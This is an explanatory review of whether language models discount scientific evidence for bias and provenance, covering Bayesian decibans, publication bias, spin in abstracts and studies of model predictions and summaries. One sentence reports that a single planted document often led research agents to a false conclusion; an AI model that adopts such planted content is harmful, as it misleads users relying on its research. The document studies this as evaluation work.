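# Can language models weigh evidence by its provenance and risk of bias?

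## What does it mean to weigh evidence by its origin and risk of bias?

Two scientific studies can report the same result and deserve very different degrees of trust. People who review medical evidence for a living therefore also assess a result's risk of bias (the chance that flaws in the study pushed the result away from the truth) and its provenance (who did the work, who paid for it and where it appeared). Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search tools, now summarise research for patients, doctors and scientists. Experiments can test whether the models adjust for these factors too, but they need some idea of how large the adjustment should be.

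Suppose a user shows a model an abstract about a new flu drug and asks whether the drug works. The abstract reports that patients on the drug recovered two days sooner than patients on a placebo, with a standard error of 0.9 days. A computer assigned the patients to their groups, neither they nor their doctors knew who had the drug, almost everyone stayed to the end, and a public agency funded the trial. A second abstract reports the same result and standard error, but the patients knew what they were taking, a quarter of them dropped out, the investigators chose recovery time as their main measure after seeing the data, and the manufacturer funded the trial. A model that relies only on the sentence reporting the results will give the same answer for both abstracts.

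Each abstract describes a randomised trial, a study in which chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. The two days are the effect size, the estimated difference the treatment makes. The standard error is the typical amount by which that estimate would vary if the investigators repeated the trial on new patients. By convention, an effect about two standard errors from zero is "statistically significant", because a drug that did nothing would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. Below, a "positive" trial has a significant result in the drug's favour, and a "null" trial does not. The standard error measures only luck, so it does not account for dropouts or funding.

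Doctors rarely rely on one trial if they can avoid it. *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, a reporting guideline for systematic reviews, defines a systematic review as one that uses explicit methods to collect and synthesise the studies on a clearly formulated question. A meta-analysis combines the studies' effect estimates into one number, usually giving more weight to estimates with smaller standard errors. This reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a flaw that the trials share. Cochrane, the international organisation whose reviews set much of the standard in medicine, notes in an older edition of its handbook that studies may agree with one another and all be flawed, and that the review's conclusion should then be weaker than if rigorous studies had agreed.

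Reviewers call it a *risk* of bias because they can see a problem in a trial, such as a quarter of the patients dropping out, but not how much it changed the result. For randomised trials, they usually use RoB 2. Cochrane's *About Risk of Bias 2 (RoB 2)* describes it as sets of questions that lead reviewers to a judgement on each specific result.

Other distortions arise outside the conduct of the trial. Publication bias occurs when a study's findings affect its chance of being published. Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, cites several comparisons in which industry-funded drug trials reached positive conclusions more often than others. Spin distorts through wording. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reprint a breast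 cancer abstract that describes the new treatment as "at least as effective" as the old one. The trial was designed to show that the new treatment delayed disease progression for longer, but it did not show this (P = .43). A neutral rewrite based on the same data concludes that the treatment "was not more effective".

A language model's ability to weigh evidence this way depends on the information available to it. When it answers from memory, it has only the numerical parameters it acquired by training on a huge body of text. It may have absorbed the claim that a drug works from hundreds of passages without keeping a usable link to the trial behind them or to the trial's funder. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system first finds documents and adds them, or passages from them, to the model's input. The model can then use provenance directly, provided that the search returns the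 passage containing it. A system that retrieves only abstracts will miss a funding statement at the end of an article.

### The Bayes factor and the deciban

The Bayes factor is the standard way to express how far evidence should move a belief. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this factor gives the odds after it. Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War manuscript that appeared in typeset form in 2015, called this the factor principle and illustrated it with invented statistics about how men die. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds that a dead man died of it are 1 to 4. Two thirds of heart-failure victims die in their beds, against a quarter of other men, so learning that this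 man died in his bed multiplies the odds by 8/3.

Codebreakers had to multiply many such factors, so Turing added their logarithms instead. His unit, the deciban, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them. Dying in bed adds 4.3 decibans for heart failure, having a father who died of it adds 3.8, and having a ground-floor bedroom adds 10, for a total of 18.1. Prior odds of 1 to 4 equal minus 6 decibans, which leaves 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure.

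Adding the scores of separate pieces of evidence is valid only if the pieces are independent, both assuming the claim is true and assuming it is false. Two journal articles about the same patients fail this condition, so a reader who adds both scores counts one trial twice. To avoid this, the reader needs to know which study each report comes from.

Decibans can also measure how much weight a model gives a result. One asks the model for its probability before and after showing it the result, then calculates the change in log-odds. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this with biological experiments in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. They did not test whether conflicts of interest or institutional affiliations change the weight, but they suggest that the same method could be used to test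 this.

### How large a discount is justified?

Suppose the flu drug has prior odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance of working. Suppose also that a trial of this size comes out positive 80% of the time if the drug works (a power of 0.8) and 5% of the time if it does nothing. A positive result then has a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.05 = 16, or 12.0 decibans. It raises the odds to 4 to 1, an 80% chance that the drug works.

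Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, added bias to this calculation through a single number, *u*. It is the proportion of analyses that would not have been positive findings but that end up reported as positive because of how people designed, analysed or presented them. If *u* is 0.2, a working drug yields a positive report in the 80% of trials that were positive anyway and in a fifth of the other 20%, which makes 0.84. A useless drug yields one in 5% of trials and in a fifth of the other 95%, which makes 0.24. The Bayes factor falls to 0.84/0.24 = 3.5, or 5.4 decibans, and belief reaches only 47%. The difference of 6.6 decibans is the discount that this amount of bias justifies. Other values of *u* give:

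| *u* | Bayes factor of a positive result | Decibans | Belief, starting from 20% | Discount in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 12.0 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 59% | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 47% | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 30% | 9.7 |

Bias weakens a positive result almost entirely by raising the denominator, the rate of false positives. It multiplies false positives almost fivefold but adds few positives for a drug that works, since most of that drug's trials are positive already. The discount applies only to positive results. A null result is still reported as null with probability 1 − *u* whether or not the drug works, so *u* cancels, and a null report from the biased team keeps its full weight of minus 6.8 decibans. Under this model, a reader who marks down everything from a distrusted source, including results that go against the source's interest, is therefore mistaken.

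Provenance helps in estimating *u*. Ioannidis argued that financial interests and a scientist's attachment to a theory may raise it, but his values of *u* were assumptions. Goodman and Greenland (2007) called his argument partly circular, because the model lets no study, not even a meta-analysis, provide more than modest evidence. They are right that there is a limit, since a trial's Bayes factor can never exceed 1/*u*, however large and precise the trial is. If *u* is 0.2, the limit is 5, and belief in the flu drug could never exceed 56%. Ioannidis (2007) denied having said that no study could be convincing. He replied that his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85% credibility, and that having a maximum was a useful feature of the model.

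The critics seem right that a single *u* can't serve for every result, which matters for testing models. A trial with a power of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand is worth 29.8 decibans at face value, and a *u* of 0.2 would cut that to 6.8. But dropping inconvenient patients or switching outcomes will push a borderline result over the 5% line far more easily than it will produce an overwhelming one, so *u* ought to shrink as the evidence gets more extreme. The discount of 6.6 decibans is fair for an ordinary significant result under stated assumptions, but it shouldn't be applied to every industry trial.

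### Selective publication hides the other trials

Publication bias need not weaken the evidence from each published trial. Suppose a journal accepts every positive trial and one null trial in ten, and looks only at the result. The chance that an honest trial is both positive and published is 0.8 × 1 if the drug works and 0.05 × 1 if it doesn't. The ratio is still 16, and it would be 16 at any acceptance rate for positive trials, because the rate multiplies both chances and cancels. Senn (2008) discusses a general form of this result, which the statistician Philip Dawid set out in 1994. Dawid showed that Bayesian conclusions already take the data fully into account, so they stay the same whether someone chose a quantity for study in advance or picked it after seeing the data. Senn called Dawid's analysis "penetrating but also rather disturbing", since frequentists, the other main school of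 statistics, generally hold that selection must affect the analysis.

Selection hides the rest of the evidence. If two null trials of the flu drug went unpublished, the full record is 12.0 − 6.8 − 6.8 = −1.6 decibans, and belief should be about 15%. A reader who sees only the positive trial arrives at 80%, even though they weighed that trial correctly.

Usually the reader doesn't know which results went unpublished and has to guess. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) gives the formulas used here. If researchers keep testing the drug until a result is published under the journal's rule above, the first published result will be positive 98% of the time for a working drug and 34% of the time for a useless one, a ratio of only 2.8. The positive trial itself is no worse, but it provides 7.5 fewer decibans of evidence because unpublished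 null trials may have preceded it. A trial registry showing that nobody had run any other trials would restore those 7.5 decibans.

When every result is published, belief in a useless drug falls by an average of 5.8 decibans per published trial. When only a tenth of the null results are published and readers don't correct for the missing ones, it falls by an average of only 0.3, so each published trial does little to correct a mistaken belief that the drug works.

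A tenth is a plausible figure. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, 3 were published as negative, 5 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 16 were not published. Both mechanisms affected these trials. The 5 recast trials are 21% of the negatives, close to the *u* of 0.2 in the example. They are a reason to discount the published results, while the 16 unpublished trials show why readers also need to allow for missing ones.

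Selective sharing of evidence can mislead at least as much as bias within individual studies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) modelled a propagandist trying to sway policy makers and found that selectively sharing other people's genuine results was in important respects more effective than producing biased research, particularly when the scientific community was large and single experiments had little statistical power. A search system that returns mostly positive trials could similarly mislead a model even if every document is accurate.

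### Recognising, judging and using

A model might fail with the flu abstracts at any of three steps, and a test that catches failures at one step can miss those at the others. The model has to recognise the relevant fact, such as that the manufacturer paid for the trial or that the patients knew what they were taking. It then has to judge what that fact implies, including the direction and rough size of the distortion. Finally, it has to use that judgement in its answer, even when the user asks only whether the drug works.

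A model that can recognise bias may not take it into account when weighing evidence. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models pairs of cancer abstracts with and without spin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, classified 97% of the abstracts correctly when asked whether spin was present, so it would have passed a benchmark that tested only detection. But when asked how beneficial the treatment looked, it rated the spun versions higher, and by a wider margin than human experts had. Every other model in the study did the same.

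Judging is harder to test because people disagree about the right answer, especially about funding. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 internists to assess abstracts about three invented drugs. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the New England Journal of Medicine's blog, describes how they varied each trial's rigour (randomisation, blinding, sample size, dropout, length of follow-up and endpoints) and, separately, its funding disclosure. The physicians were less willing to believe and act on industry-funded trials, whatever their quality, according to a summary by the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. This worried the investigators, who thought rigour should come first, but the blog post defended the physicians. Other doctors have reacted differently. The trial with general practitioners found no evidence that disclosure had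 a large effect on their confidence. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, average credibility ratings were 4.64 with an industry funding disclosure and 4.76 without, a difference easily explained by chance.

In terms of *u*, the dispute is over how much a reader learns from the funding source once they know the methods. If an abstract disclosed every relevant choice, the sponsor's name would add nothing and a further discount would count the same flaw twice, but abstracts disclose much less. Internal company documents released in litigation, which the trial with general practitioners also cites, showed that firms reported favourable results selectively and reinterpreted others to suit their drug. A reader of the abstract would have noticed neither. Some discount for funding, beyond any for the visible methods, therefore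 seems justified, though it should be smaller than the whole difference between industry trials and other trials. Cochrane's current standards treat the two separately. Reviewers must rate the risk of bias of the main results. Under a separate, less binding standard, they should also consider whether a trial raises "notable concern about conflicts of interest" and how that might have affected its design or result, but the standard attaches no number to that concern.

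## Do language models inherit publication bias from the scientific literature?

Journals mostly publish positive results, and language models train on what they publish, so the models might be too optimistic about experiments. Researchers have measured this bias in journals well, but whether models inherit it is much less certain, because most tests of the models so far have measured something else.

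### How positive the published record is

*"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010) analysed 2,434 papers that declared they had tested a hypothesis, drawn at random from 10,837 journals. Of these, 84% reported full or partial support for the hypothesis, ranging from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. A larger sample in Fanelli's *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2012) showed the share rising between 1990 and 2007, from 70% to 86% according to *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*. The absolute number of negative results did not decline, so the 2012 title is slightly overstated.

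A count of published papers can't reveal how many results are missing. Nissen and colleagues point out that a high positive share could come partly from more powerful experiments and from researchers testing claims they already think likely. Measuring the selection itself requires a list of every experiment that anyone ran. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found one in the archive of TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists on representative samples of Americans. TESS puts proposals through peer review and requires adequate statistical power, so the unpublished experiments weren't simply the bad ones. The fate of 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 was as follows:

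| Result | Experiments run | Never written up | Written up, unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 |

About 62% of the strong results were published, against 21% of the null ones. Most of the filtering happened before any editor saw a paper. Researchers never wrote up 65% of their null results, and among the experiments they did write up, the result made no significant difference to whether they were published. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had dropped a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication. Two others later published support for their original hypothesis using smaller convenience samples.

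The TESS counts also show how much of a positive literature selection can account for. If mixed results count as positive, as partial support did for Fanelli, then 91% of the published experiments were positive, almost exactly Fanelli's figure for psychology. But 78% of all the experiments were positive too, so selective publication added only about 12 points. (The researchers' own descriptions decided what counted as strong or null, so any flattering analysis is already inside the 78%.)

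A comparison within psychology found a much larger difference. In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of 152 standard papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. They think the format plausibly reduces publication bias, false positives from flexible analysis, or both. Researchers may also choose it for riskier hypotheses, which would exaggerate the difference. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two other comparisons of psychology papers with and without a plan filed in advance. Positive results were less common with a plan in both, at 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. Every comparison shows a tilt toward positive results, but its size depends heavily on which papers are compared.

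### Why a model might inherit the tilt

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that a model trained mainly on positive results acquires a distorted picture of science in which most experiments succeed. This could happen because models learn to predict the next words of a text, and journals report support for the hypothesis in about nine of every ten psychology experiments they publish. A model could learn this proportion, which is accurate for published experiments, and wrongly apply it when a user describes an experiment that nobody has run yet.

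A language model could correct for publication bias if it had some idea of how much more likely a strong result is to be published than a null one. In the TESS data, published strong results outnumber published null results 5.6 to 1, and a strong result was 2.95 times as likely as a null one to be published. Dividing 5.6 by 2.95 gives 1.9 to 1, the true ratio among the experiments that TESS ran.

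Models have had some chance to learn about publication bias, because their training text includes failed replications, critiques, registry entries and papers like Fanelli's. For example, after years of positive papers on ego depletion, the claim that exerting self-control uses up a limited supply of it, a large preregistered replication in many laboratories found little support for the effect. A model trained on both the positive papers and the replication has reason to doubt the effect, so the bias of the literature alone doesn't determine what the model will say. The model may still give more weight to the older papers if there are many more of them, and nothing about the training process guarantees otherwise.

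### The null result gap

Ego depletion is an example from *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, June 2026), a paper about "AI scientist" systems, which search the literature, propose hypotheses and evaluate their own output. Chauhan tried to quantify the distortion such systems start from. The null result gap Δ is the probability that the literature presents a hypothesis as successful, minus the probability that the hypothesis is true or replicates, both taken over the hypotheses in the literature. For psychology, Chauhan sets the first probability at 0.92 and the second at 0.36, the share of 100 psychology studies that replicated when the Open Science Collaboration repeated them. The gap is therefore 0.56. Chauhan's rougher estimates of the gap for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35.

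The subtraction treats a finding that fails to replicate as false, but a replication can miss a real effect by chance. If replications have 80% power to detect a real effect and "confirm" a false one 5% of the time, a replication rate of 36% implies that 41% of the findings were true. With 50% power, the figure would be 69%. The gap could therefore range from 0.23 to 0.51, depending on the power assumed, which the definition doesn't specify.

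Trial registries allow a cleaner measurement in medicine. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* reports that 94% of the 74 registered antidepressant trials described earlier appeared positive from the published literature, compared with 51% in the US regulator's analysis. Both figures concern the same programme of trials, so measuring the 43-point gap requires no replications.

Chauhan then argues that an AI pipeline enlarges the gap at three stages. The search favours positive papers (a multiplier of 1.4), the model writes them up too confidently (1.3), and an automated judge prefers the confident version (1.2). Multiplying these gives an amplification index of 2.18. None of the three multipliers was measured in such a pipeline. The 1.4, for instance, is loosely based on the 40-point difference in publication rates that Franco and colleagues found, although Chauhan concedes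 that a difference in points is not a multiplier. Chauhan describes all three as first-order estimates and shows that more cautious values still give an index of 1.52 or 1.33. However, the index cannot fall below 1, because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1. A model that marked positive results down would need a multiplier below 1, so the formula assumes that models don't do this, which is the assumption that most needs testing.

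The arithmetic also breaks down when Chauhan multiplies the psychology gap by the index. The result is 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22, but a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Chauhan says the result is an index, not a probability, and indicates a "saturated" system. Applying the multipliers to odds, which have no upper limit, would be more natural. A literature that is 92% positive has odds of 11.5 to 1. Multiplying by 2.18 gives 25 to 1, or 96%, and the gap grows from 0.56 to 0.60. In a field where only half the published results are positive, the same multipliers would raise the share from 50% to 69%. If Chauhan's multipliers are roughly right, a pipeline adds the most bias in fairly balanced literatures and little in psychology, where journals already publish mostly positive results.

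### Asking models to predict results

The natural test is to describe an experiment to a model, withhold the result and ask for a prediction. *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, compared several language models with HINT, a specialised network that predicts trial success from the drug, the disease and the eligibility criteria. GPT-4 labelled every successful trial a success but identified only 5.9% of the failures. GPT-3.5 identified 0.8% and Llama 3 identified 9.2%. HINT identified 47% of the failures but missed 42% of the successes.

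This is weak evidence of severe optimism, even for 2024. The models were tested on different sets of trials, and the breakdown by disease lists 2,163 for GPT-3.5 and only 38 for GPT-4. For GPT-4o, the article's text and its table give different results. The yes-or-no format is a bigger problem. If 60% of trials succeed and a model can't tell which, its most accurate strategy is to call every one a success. It would then miss every failure without overestimating any trial's chance of success.

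Lee's proposal of April 2026 avoids this by asking for probabilities. It would take 200 to 500 completed trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, show several models only what was known at the start (the hypothesis, drug, disease, phase and design), and compare the models' stated chances of success with the outcomes. Lee expects the models to overestimate the chance of success for trials that failed. That measure can also mislead, because if 60% of the trials succeeded, a calibrated forecaster who couldn't tell them apart would give every trial a 60% chance, including the failures. A better measure of overoptimism is the average stated probability across all the trials minus the share that succeeded.

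In a second experiment, Lee would add context to the same questions: related successful trials, related failed trials, both, or both with a note on whether each failure reflected flawed methods, a sound experiment that found no effect, or an unclear cause. Lee predicts that a model shown only the successes will do worse than one shown no trials. The results would be easier to interpret than those of a memory test because the experimenter would know exactly which evidence the model received. Lee reports no data for either experiment.

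*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, November 2026) is the closest test since then. Koyun gave three models the registered protocols of 655 trials with results posted in 2023 or later, and asked them to predict the difference between the treatment and comparison groups in the share of patients who reached the outcome, with a 90% interval. The test covered 878 such comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5's squared error was 57% lower than that of a baseline that always guesses the average effect. It was still 46% lower when every field that identified the treatment was withheld. So the model predicted mostly from the condition, the endpoint and the type of comparison, and knowing the specific drug added a modest amount. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, the gain from knowing the drug was so small that it was at the limit of what the test could detect.

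Two of Koyun's variations are relevant to optimism. When Koyun swapped the two groups, Sonnet 5's prediction changed sign in 86% of the comparisons where it had predicted a real difference. This rules out the simplest bias, in which a model expects whichever group is labelled "treatment" to do better. Koyun also replaced the drug with an irrelevant one, such as the allergy medicine loratadine in heart and diabetes trials. In placebo-controlled trials, the predicted effect shrank by 7.3 percentage points, but the new predictions still tracked the old ones with a slope of 0.59, missing the target of less than 0.5 that Koyun had set in advance. Sonnet 5 may expect certain kinds of trial to find an effect almost regardless of the drug, which would be consistent with an inherited bias. But it may instead have inferred the original drug from the rest of the protocol, since Haiku 4.5 still guessed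 the drug's class 45% of the time when the name was removed.

All three models were overconfident. Sonnet 5's 90% intervals contained the true result 70% of the time, and the smaller models' intervals did so 58% to 63% of the time. An interval can miss by being too low or too high, so these figures don't show whether the models were optimistic, and neither does squared error. Averaging the predictions minus the results, with the sign kept, would answer Lee's question. Anyone could do this easily, because Koyun released every model output.

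Even that average would need qualifying, because sponsors post results for only a minority of the trials they are required to report, so the registry's results are a selected sample too. A model trained on a trial's published results may also be reproducing them from memory instead of predicting them. Koyun could check this only with Llama 3.1 70B, on 217 comparisons from after its training data ended. For these comparisons, the gain from specifying the drug was 0.01 on a scale where 1 would mean no remaining error, compared with 0.10 for the earlier trials, but the uncertainty was too large to show that memory explained the difference.

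Work in the social sciences has mostly measured how accurate models' predictions are, not whether they are biased in one direction. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. All of those experiments had been published, so a bias toward predicting the kinds of results that get published could only have raised the accuracy. A high correlation between predicted and actual effects wouldn't rule out bias either, since predictions can correlate highly with actual effects even when every prediction is twice the actual size. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has models judge which of two research ideas will do better. That is useful for choosing projects, but it can't reveal whether a model is equally overoptimistic about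 both ideas.

### Optimism that has nothing to do with journals

If a signed test did show that models overestimate trials, the literature would not be the only suspect. Models might overestimate the chance of success in everything. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure such a general tilt. In July 2026 they reported results for 16 models on 60 everyday scenarios about exams, projects, businesses, policies and health habits, none of them a clinical trial. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. These should add up to 100%. The score, which they call Skew, is the stated chance of success minus what the stated chance of failure implies:

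Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Fourteen models were classed as optimistic, from Gemini Pro 3.1 at +4.2 to GLM-4.7-flash at +16.6. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were classed as pessimistic.

But the formula measures whether a model gives too high a probability to whichever outcome the question mentions, not whether the model is optimistic. Without the brackets, it is P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats success and failure identically. A model that answers 60% for success and 55% for failure scores +15, and so does one that answers 55% for success and 60% for failure. A very optimistic model that answers 95% for success and 5% for failure scores zero. The paper's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15 and would count as pessimism.

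On average, GPT-5.4-mini put success at 57.3% and failure at 55.8%, for a Skew of +13.1, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as inflation of both answers rather than optimism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 43.4% and 48.9%. Rescaling each pair to total 100% puts success at 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47% for Sonnet 4.6. The two models therefore differ by almost 21 points on Skew but only about 4 points on the rescaled estimate of success. Because the scenarios have no known answers, we can't tell which model is closer to the truth.

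*OptimismBench* shows that a tilt can come from something other than the scientific literature. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat versions that developers made from them by further training. This training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs, in one case from +1.9 to +21.9, though that Llama base model gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. Since each base model and its chat version trained on the same scientific papers, the papers can't explain the difference between them. Anyone who finds that a chat model overestimates trials should therefore check whether its base model does too. The skew vanished when a scenario stated the base rate, because every model simply repeated it.

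Studies that compare a model's predictions with known outcomes give better evidence of general optimism. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model on open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each of 87 problems, but solved 9 (10%). In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 overestimated the chance that a learner would get the next step of a problem right by 33 percentage points, and by 47 points when it had more context. Missing null results are an unlikely explanation for that error, because journals don't select which of a student's answers are recorded. A model with the same tendency would overestimate the results of clinical trials even if every trial had been published.

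### What a comparison across fields would show

Publication bias differs between fields, while a model's general optimism presumably varies much less. Lee therefore suggests comparing, for several medical fields, the share of published results that are positive with the actual success rate in trial registries. Lee argues that if a model's errors are larger in the fields with more publication bias, that would be evidence that the bias causes them.

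As it stands, the test could come out positive for a model that has learned nothing from the literature. For example, suppose 90% of published results are positive in each of two fields, but 60% of trials actually succeed in the first and 30% in the second. A model that answers 50% to every question is 10 points too low in the first field and 20 points too high in the second. The gap between the published and actual success rates is 30 points in the first and 60 in the second. The model's errors rise with the gap because both are calculated by subtracting the actual success rate.

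Comparing fields with the same success rate but different amounts of missing evidence would help separate inherited publication bias from general optimism. Suppose 45% of trials succeed in each of two fields, but published results are 60% positive in one and 90% positive in the other. A generally optimistic model will overestimate success by about the same amount in both, while a model that learned its expectations from journals will give higher probabilities in the second. A convincing test would need many fields, since any two will differ in other ways, and their publication bias would have to vary widely, which may be hard to find within medicine. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) estimates that results can be found for 66–79% of registered insomnia trials, 59–74% of antidepressant trials and 65–79% of type 2 diabetes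 trials. Those ranges overlap almost completely, so these three fields would be a poor choice.

A simpler test would hold the field constant by using only psychology studies. One could describe a study to a model and ask how likely it is that the results supported the hypothesis, saying in one version that the study appeared as an ordinary article and in another that it was a Registered Report. The answers should average about 96% for ordinary articles and 44% for Registered Reports, the rates of positive results that Scheel and colleagues found. A model that has learned only the overall rate of positive results in journals will give much the same answer to both versions.

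## Do models repeat spin and retracted findings when they search and summarise?

A model with no bias of its own can still mislead a user by passing on spin or retracted findings. Distortion can enter when the model searches for papers and when it summarises them. Chauhan's amplification index relied on rough estimates for both stages. Other researchers have measured parts of each, mostly with models from 2023 to 2025.

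### What the search returns

A journal can publish a null result in full and still leave it very hard to find. The main databases search a paper's title, abstract and keywords but not its full text, and researchers who test many outcomes tend to put the positive ones in the abstract. Duyx, Swaen and colleagues measured the effect for diesel exhaust and bladder cancer in *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias* (2019). They searched for diesel exhaust and any kind of cancer, read the full texts, and found 28 articles on cohort studies (which follow groups of people over time) that reported a result for bladder cancer. A search restricted to bladder cancer missed 16 of them because they didn't mention the bladder in a searchable field.

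The 12 articles gave a pooled relative risk of 1.10 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.25), or 10% more bladder cancer among exposed people. All 28 gave 1.03 (0.96 to 1.11). The intervals overlap substantially, so the difference is weak evidence about the size of the bias. Duyx and colleagues also chose a topic where they expected studies to cover many outcomes. A drug trial with a single main outcome will usually name it in the abstract, so fewer such trials should be missed.

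Duyx and colleagues didn't test language models, but a tool that matches questions to abstracts would miss the same kind of study. The question "Does diesel exhaust cause bladder cancer?" resembles an abstract reporting that it does much more closely than an abstract about cancer in general, from a paper that reports its null result for the bladder only in a table. Searching full texts would fix much of this.

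AI research agents miss most of the relevant literature. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers found by seven "deep research" agents, which run many searches before writing a report, with the papers that experts had cited. The best agent, o3, found 21% of them, and none of three newer agents found more than about 25%. If an agent missed supporting papers and papers with null results equally often, its answer would be less certain but not biased. *TaxoBench* did not test whether agents miss one kind more often, but the diesel example is a reason to suspect that they do. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a single planted document often led agents to adopt a false conclusion, even on tasks they had previously solved.

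### How spin changes a model's rating

Even when a search returns the right trial, the abstract may be misleading. Yun and colleagues cite a finding that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when the trial's main result is not significant. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin in single studies, systematic reviews and meta-analyses.

The abstracts that Yun and colleagues used came from an earlier experiment with human readers. The original abstracts reported 30 cancer trials that had found no significant difference on any main outcome, but they overstated the treatments' benefit. The earlier researchers rewrote each abstract without spin, kept it within 25 words of the original length, and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A" so that readers couldn't rely on what they already knew.

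Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the spun version 3.38 points higher than the neutral one, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians and cancer researchers in the earlier experiment. The gap was 3.13 for GPT-4o and 2.50 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Specialised medical models did no better as a group, with gaps ranging from 1.24 for BioMedGPT 7B, which sometimes failed to give a valid number, to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B. The human experts also rated the spun trials 0.59 points lower for rigour, so they may have sensed that something was wrong, but the models' ratings showed less of this effect.

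It is fair to expect no gap between the two versions when the spun one still reports the trial's non-significant main result, as in the breast cancer abstract quoted earlier. Some gap is excusable when a reader sees only a favourable comparison and can't work out the overall result, even if they are suspicious. For a trial of a technique for detecting precancerous changes in the cervix, the passage that Yun and colleagues print from the spun version gives a favourable comparison, 14.4% against 11.4%, for women with mildly abnormal test results. The neutral version gives the rates for all the women, 21.8% against 19.9%, which did not differ significantly. However, the human experts faced the same difficulty, and their gap was about a fifth as large as the models'.

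Simplifying the abstracts neither removed the spin nor clearly added to it. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts for a fifth-grader, then had three models rate the treatment's benefit from the rewrites. The gaps between ratings for the spun and neutral versions were 2.47 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, almost the same as for the original abstracts (2.50, 3.57 and 4.40). Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, for example, rewrote a spun leukaemia abstract to say that using the treatment "was a good thing for survival", but rewrote the neutral version to say that the treatment wasn't better than the regular medicine. The study included no lay readers, so the effect on actual patients is unknown.

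A later experiment with the same models used 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The average gap was smaller, at 1.99. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions for this experiment, and it may have removed less of the spin than the human editors did in the earlier one. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat on newer ones.

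### Why a model can detect spin and still be moved by it

Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin almost perfectly, yet its benefit ratings moved by 2.50 points. The detection prompt explained what spin is, gave examples and asked whether the abstract contained any. The separate benefit prompt didn't mention spin, asked for a number without an explanation, and didn't tell the model to check the conclusion against the data. The model may therefore not have used its ability to detect spin when it rated benefit.

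A model may also score well at detecting spin without working out what the trial found. Both neutral abstracts that Yun and colleagues print conclude that the treatment "was not more effective". If most of the others do too, a model could tell the neutral versions from the spun ones by that phrase alone.

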